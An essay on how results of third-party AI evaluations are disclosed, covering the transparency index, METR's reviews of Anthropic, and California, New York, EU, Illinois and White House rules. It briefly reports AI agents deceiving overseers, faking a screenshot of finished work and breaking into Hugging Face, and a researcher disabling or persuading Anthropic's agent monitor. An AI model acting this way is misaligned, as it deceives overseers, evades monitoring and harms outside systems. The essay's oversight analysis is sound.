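The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index does little to get these results disclosed. One of its new indicators covers whether the developer coordinates evaluation with government bodies, but Wan and colleagues define it without mentioning what the government found.

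### Plenty of evaluations, few that outsiders can use

The index's broader findings are similar. Wan and colleagues found that developers ran a wide range of evaluations on their main models, but that outsiders could make little use of them because developers said too little about their methods and only some let third parties test a model before release. Just two of the 13 developers gave outsiders what they would need to repeat the capability tests.

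Wan and colleagues cite research showing that "minor" implementation details, such as how a tester words the instructions or decides which answers to accept, can have an outsized effect on a score. So if Merrow publishes only a score of 14 out of 40, a reader can't tell whether its model is weaker than a rival that scored 20 on the same tasks or the rival got more attempts.

Overlap between the test and the training data causes a different problem, and none of the 13 developers disclosed it adequately. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the model saw 30 of them, with answers, during training. If it gets those 30 right and half of the other 70, the published score is 65%, although the model can answer only about half the questions it hasn't seen. An outside tester who uses the same public questions will also get 65%, but one who writes new questions will get something nearer 50%. This is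 one of the better reasons to want outside testers' results published.

However, if testers publish their code and prompts, as the index demands, the questions may end up in the next model's training data, and the test then stops measuring what it was meant to measure. So a careful tester may have to choose between letting others repeat the test this year and being able to use it next year. Releasing a sample of the questions and keeping the rest private is a sensible compromise, but it wouldn't satisfy a strict reading of the rule.

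Contracts can also keep information from the public. Wan and colleagues write that if an agreement forbids a developer to disclose something, they generally award the point as long as the developer is clear about the obligation. This is fair when a supplier insists on secrecy, but it would be much less fair if applied to an outside test, because the developer often writes the confidentiality agreement.

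Developers don't seem to be moving towards fuller disclosure on their own. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall must come from the harder questions, but Wan and colleagues also found companies that had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. Five of the largest companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the exact middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. On several topics, they don't expect market forces to improve disclosure, and they think policymakers should consider intervening.

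Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. In its progress report for September to November 2025, METR mentions AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A standard like this could make reports easier to compare if developers agree to tests on its terms.

### Reasons to withhold results

Some results shouldn't be public, at least not right away. A METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents found fairly simple ways to disable it or persuade it not to raise an alarm. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, quotes the researcher calling this "a pretty severe vulnerability". People outside Anthropic have good reason to want to know that the monitor had flaws, but they don't need the exact wording that got past it, which could help an attacker or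 even a later model trained on the report.

The same problem is worse in biology. If a tester reports that a model gave real help with a particular step in making a pathogen, a would-be attacker learns which step to ask about. A tester can usually give an overall score without revealing the step, but the more the score depends on a few dangerous questions, the less a reader can check it.

Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing what sped up his company's research would give other developers a roadmap. But Cotra, who works at METR, lists rivals learning from each other as one of the main benefits of publishing. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they study competitors' papers and system cards to see how others handle practical problems such as monitoring, and she thinks these documents usually lack the detail those researchers need.

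The two disagree less than this suggests, because they discuss different information. Everyone should want competitors to copy a better way to catch a misbehaving agent, but people who worry about the speed of progress might not want them to copy a faster way to train models. But the same evidence can provide both kinds of information. A chart of how much work AI agents do at Anthropic would show outsiders how much could go wrong there and show rivals what is worth automating.

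Secrecy also hinders the evaluators. The essay *total research transparency would be nice*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report. METR's contacts at the companies sent their answers up the management chain, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received "a Very Official Response". For months, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. Once the companies had finished redacting, the group could talk to more people, who raised many new considerations. The analysis would probably have been better if those people had been able to join in earlier. People who argue for confidentiality usually overlook this harm because they assume that withholding information affects only the readers of the final report.

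### What a summary of redactions can tell readers

One reply is that an evaluator can disclose that information was removed without revealing it. METR opened its November 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report with a short redaction summary. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It added that the review described every redaction important to its conclusions.

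The second right is worth more than the first, as an invented case shows. Suppose Tarn reports that Merrow's model probably can't carry out a cyberattack alone, and Merrow removes one page from the report. Readers don't need the page if it listed the names of the servers Tarn used, but if it held the only test Tarn found convincing, they are left with only Tarn's opinion. To distinguish these cases, readers need a note on whether the conclusion depended on the page, not just a note that Merrow redacted it.

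California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the developer writes this description itself, and doesn't have to say whether the conclusion would hold without the redacted evidence.

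In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR says it also tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. That evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of an earlier report. Readers can then discount the marked parts of the review or ask Anthropic about them.

A redaction summary can't replace the evidence, as METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving shows. Some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", METR wrote, in a line quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Infobae, the public report still includes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these guesses very weak evidence.

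The effect is most obvious in METR's conclusion about the coming year. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress. Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Zvi notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so readers can't judge whether METR was right to be unsure.

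Even so, the public learned something new. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put its speed-up at about 1.7 times its earlier pace. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't yet released. Both the higher figure and the explanation came from an outsider that had seen the unreleased results, and a company's system card for a single model was unlikely to include them.

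### California and New York: say who was involved

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

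SB 53 doesn't require developers to involve outside evaluators. A company can meet the disclosure requirement by writing "no third party evaluated this model." In this respect the law is closer to pure disclosure than the 2023 index was, because a developer couldn't earn the index's point for outside capability tests by admitting that there had been none.

If Tarn's test of Merrow's model concerned catastrophic risk, keeping it completely secret (case 1) would be hard to reconcile with California's SB 53. Naming Tarn without giving its findings (case 2) might well be enough, because the only results Merrow has to summarise are those of its own risk assessments, and these include an outside test only if Merrow treated it as part of that work. If Merrow also describes Tarn's findings as "broadly in line" with its own (case 3), it must comply with SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading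 statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But a regulator would need to see Tarn's figures to know there was anything to investigate.

A company also has to publish a general safety framework that covers, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Readers can at least check whether the plans in this framework match what the company did for a particular model, as described in that model's transparency report.

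New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach of relying on published frameworks and reports, and it doesn't require companies to hire outside testers or give them access. It is stricter than California's law about accidents, which developers must report to the state within 72 hours.

### The European code: test first, publish some of it

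The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring an outside test. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent outside evaluation is in the safety chapter, which applies only to the most powerful models.

Under that chapter, a company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. The company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. The first exception could cover many routine updates. The second is reasonable today, when so few organisations do this work, but a company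 could abuse it by setting terms that no good evaluator would accept.

The results go mainly to the regulator. The company sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model and includes any reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that decision. The public gets only a summarised version, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company can leave out material if publishing it would weaken the model's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

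Merrow could therefore comply fully while ordinary readers saw only a high-level description of Tarn's work. But under the code, outside evaluators should be able to keep control over publishing their own findings. This allows case 4, in which Tarn publishes its report, but doesn't guarantee it.

A less noticed part of the code may matter more to the public, because it lets evaluators publish their findings without asking the company's permission. After releasing a model, companies that sign the code are supposed to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it. They are also not supposed to retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided that the evaluators act responsibly.

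It's too early to say how much difference the code has made. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed it scored slightly higher on transparency than those that hadn't. But most of the gap came from subjects such as usage policies, and the index covered models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, two months before the code came out.

### Audits in Illinois and at the White House

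Unlike the other state laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits' value will depend heavily on the standard auditors use. If they check a company against its own safety framework, a vague framework will be easy to meet. Auditing against detailed rules would require someone to write those rules first.

Cotra doubts that anyone can write them yet. She argues that the field lacks even a shared understanding of how large the risk of losing control of AI is and how well companies' precautions work. Researchers have some time before 2028, but not much, given all they would have to settle.

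No law requires the audits promised at the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tom's Guide points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what information reaches the public. An auditor who reports to a board committee might well improve a company's behaviour, but the public would not necessarily learn what the auditor found.

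| Text | What it asks for | Must an outsider examine anything? | Where outside testing belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published statement of how far third-party evaluators were involved | No | Transparency, with a mention in the safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No | Transparency |
| EU code of practice | Independent tests for systemic risks, with reports to the regulator | Yes, with two exceptions | Safety and security |
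| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Yes | Audit |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Yes, but only as a voluntary promise | Audit and company governance |

The heading affects what a company must do to comply. A California company meets its duty by publishing a true statement about outside evaluators, even if the statement is that it used none. Under the European code, a company meets its duty once the tests are done and the AI Office has the reports, even if the public sees almost nothing. Lawmakers have in effect treated disclosure and testing as separate obligations, and no text in the table clearly requires an outside evaluator to test a model and then publish the full result.

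Most of these rules also begin to apply when a company releases a model. Secure AI Now argues that this is too late, because companies use their most capable models internally, often for months, before selling them. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents overstepped their tasks, deceived the people in charge of them, or both. In one, an agent faked a screenshot of a web application as evidence that it had finished the job. SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it poses, but the law doesn't require them to publish those summaries.

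Secure AI Now wants Congress to make assessments like METR's mandatory. It notes that only four companies took part in the Frontier Risk Report and that any of them could have dropped out without saying so. A law could easily fix both problems, but it would be harder for a law to settle who chooses the evaluator or what the evaluator should look for. METR has been working on the second question.

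### METR's proposal for informing the public

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published in 2026, METR starts from what the public needs to know about AI development inside companies, and proposes how developers could work with it to produce and share the evidence. It divides the subject into three areas:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse.
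- **Control:** whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **AI research:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of the company's capabilities.

In the first area, this goes far beyond an ordinary capability score. If a company reports 40 incidents in the spring and five in the autumn, its models may have become better behaved, or they may have learned to avoid its monitors because the company trained them in the meantime on behaviour the monitors could detect. The number of incidents can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to look at how the company trained the models.

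In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR had set out how such an inquiry might work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it closely. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether particular training tasks had encouraged the behaviour. They would need to run the model themselves and analyse its training data to find out, which is far more access than most outside testers have had.

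Cotra's personal essay of September 2026 gives the fullest argument about what to publish afterwards. She thinks investigators should aim for "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could read the evidence and form their own view on difficult questions instead of trusting its judgement. They could also tell which evaluators were good. A company that picked a friendly evaluator would find it harder to pass off a gentle report as a thorough one.

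Cotra admits that her own side falls short of this. METR and Redwood Research published an appendix on their methods for the Hugging Face investigation, but didn't release their prompts or code. Under the 2025 index, a developer that withheld these would not get the point for reproducibility. Cotra blames limited time and the need to work around redactions, but she still thinks a careful reader of the report could interpret it about as well as she can.

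This is much harder to say of METR's next big report, on the speed of Anthropic's research. METR had more access and more time, but according to Infobae, it admitted that the result didn't achieve transparency about the evidence. Researchers at both Anthropic and METR were unsure how to interpret some of the data, which is when Cotra would want other scientists to see it.
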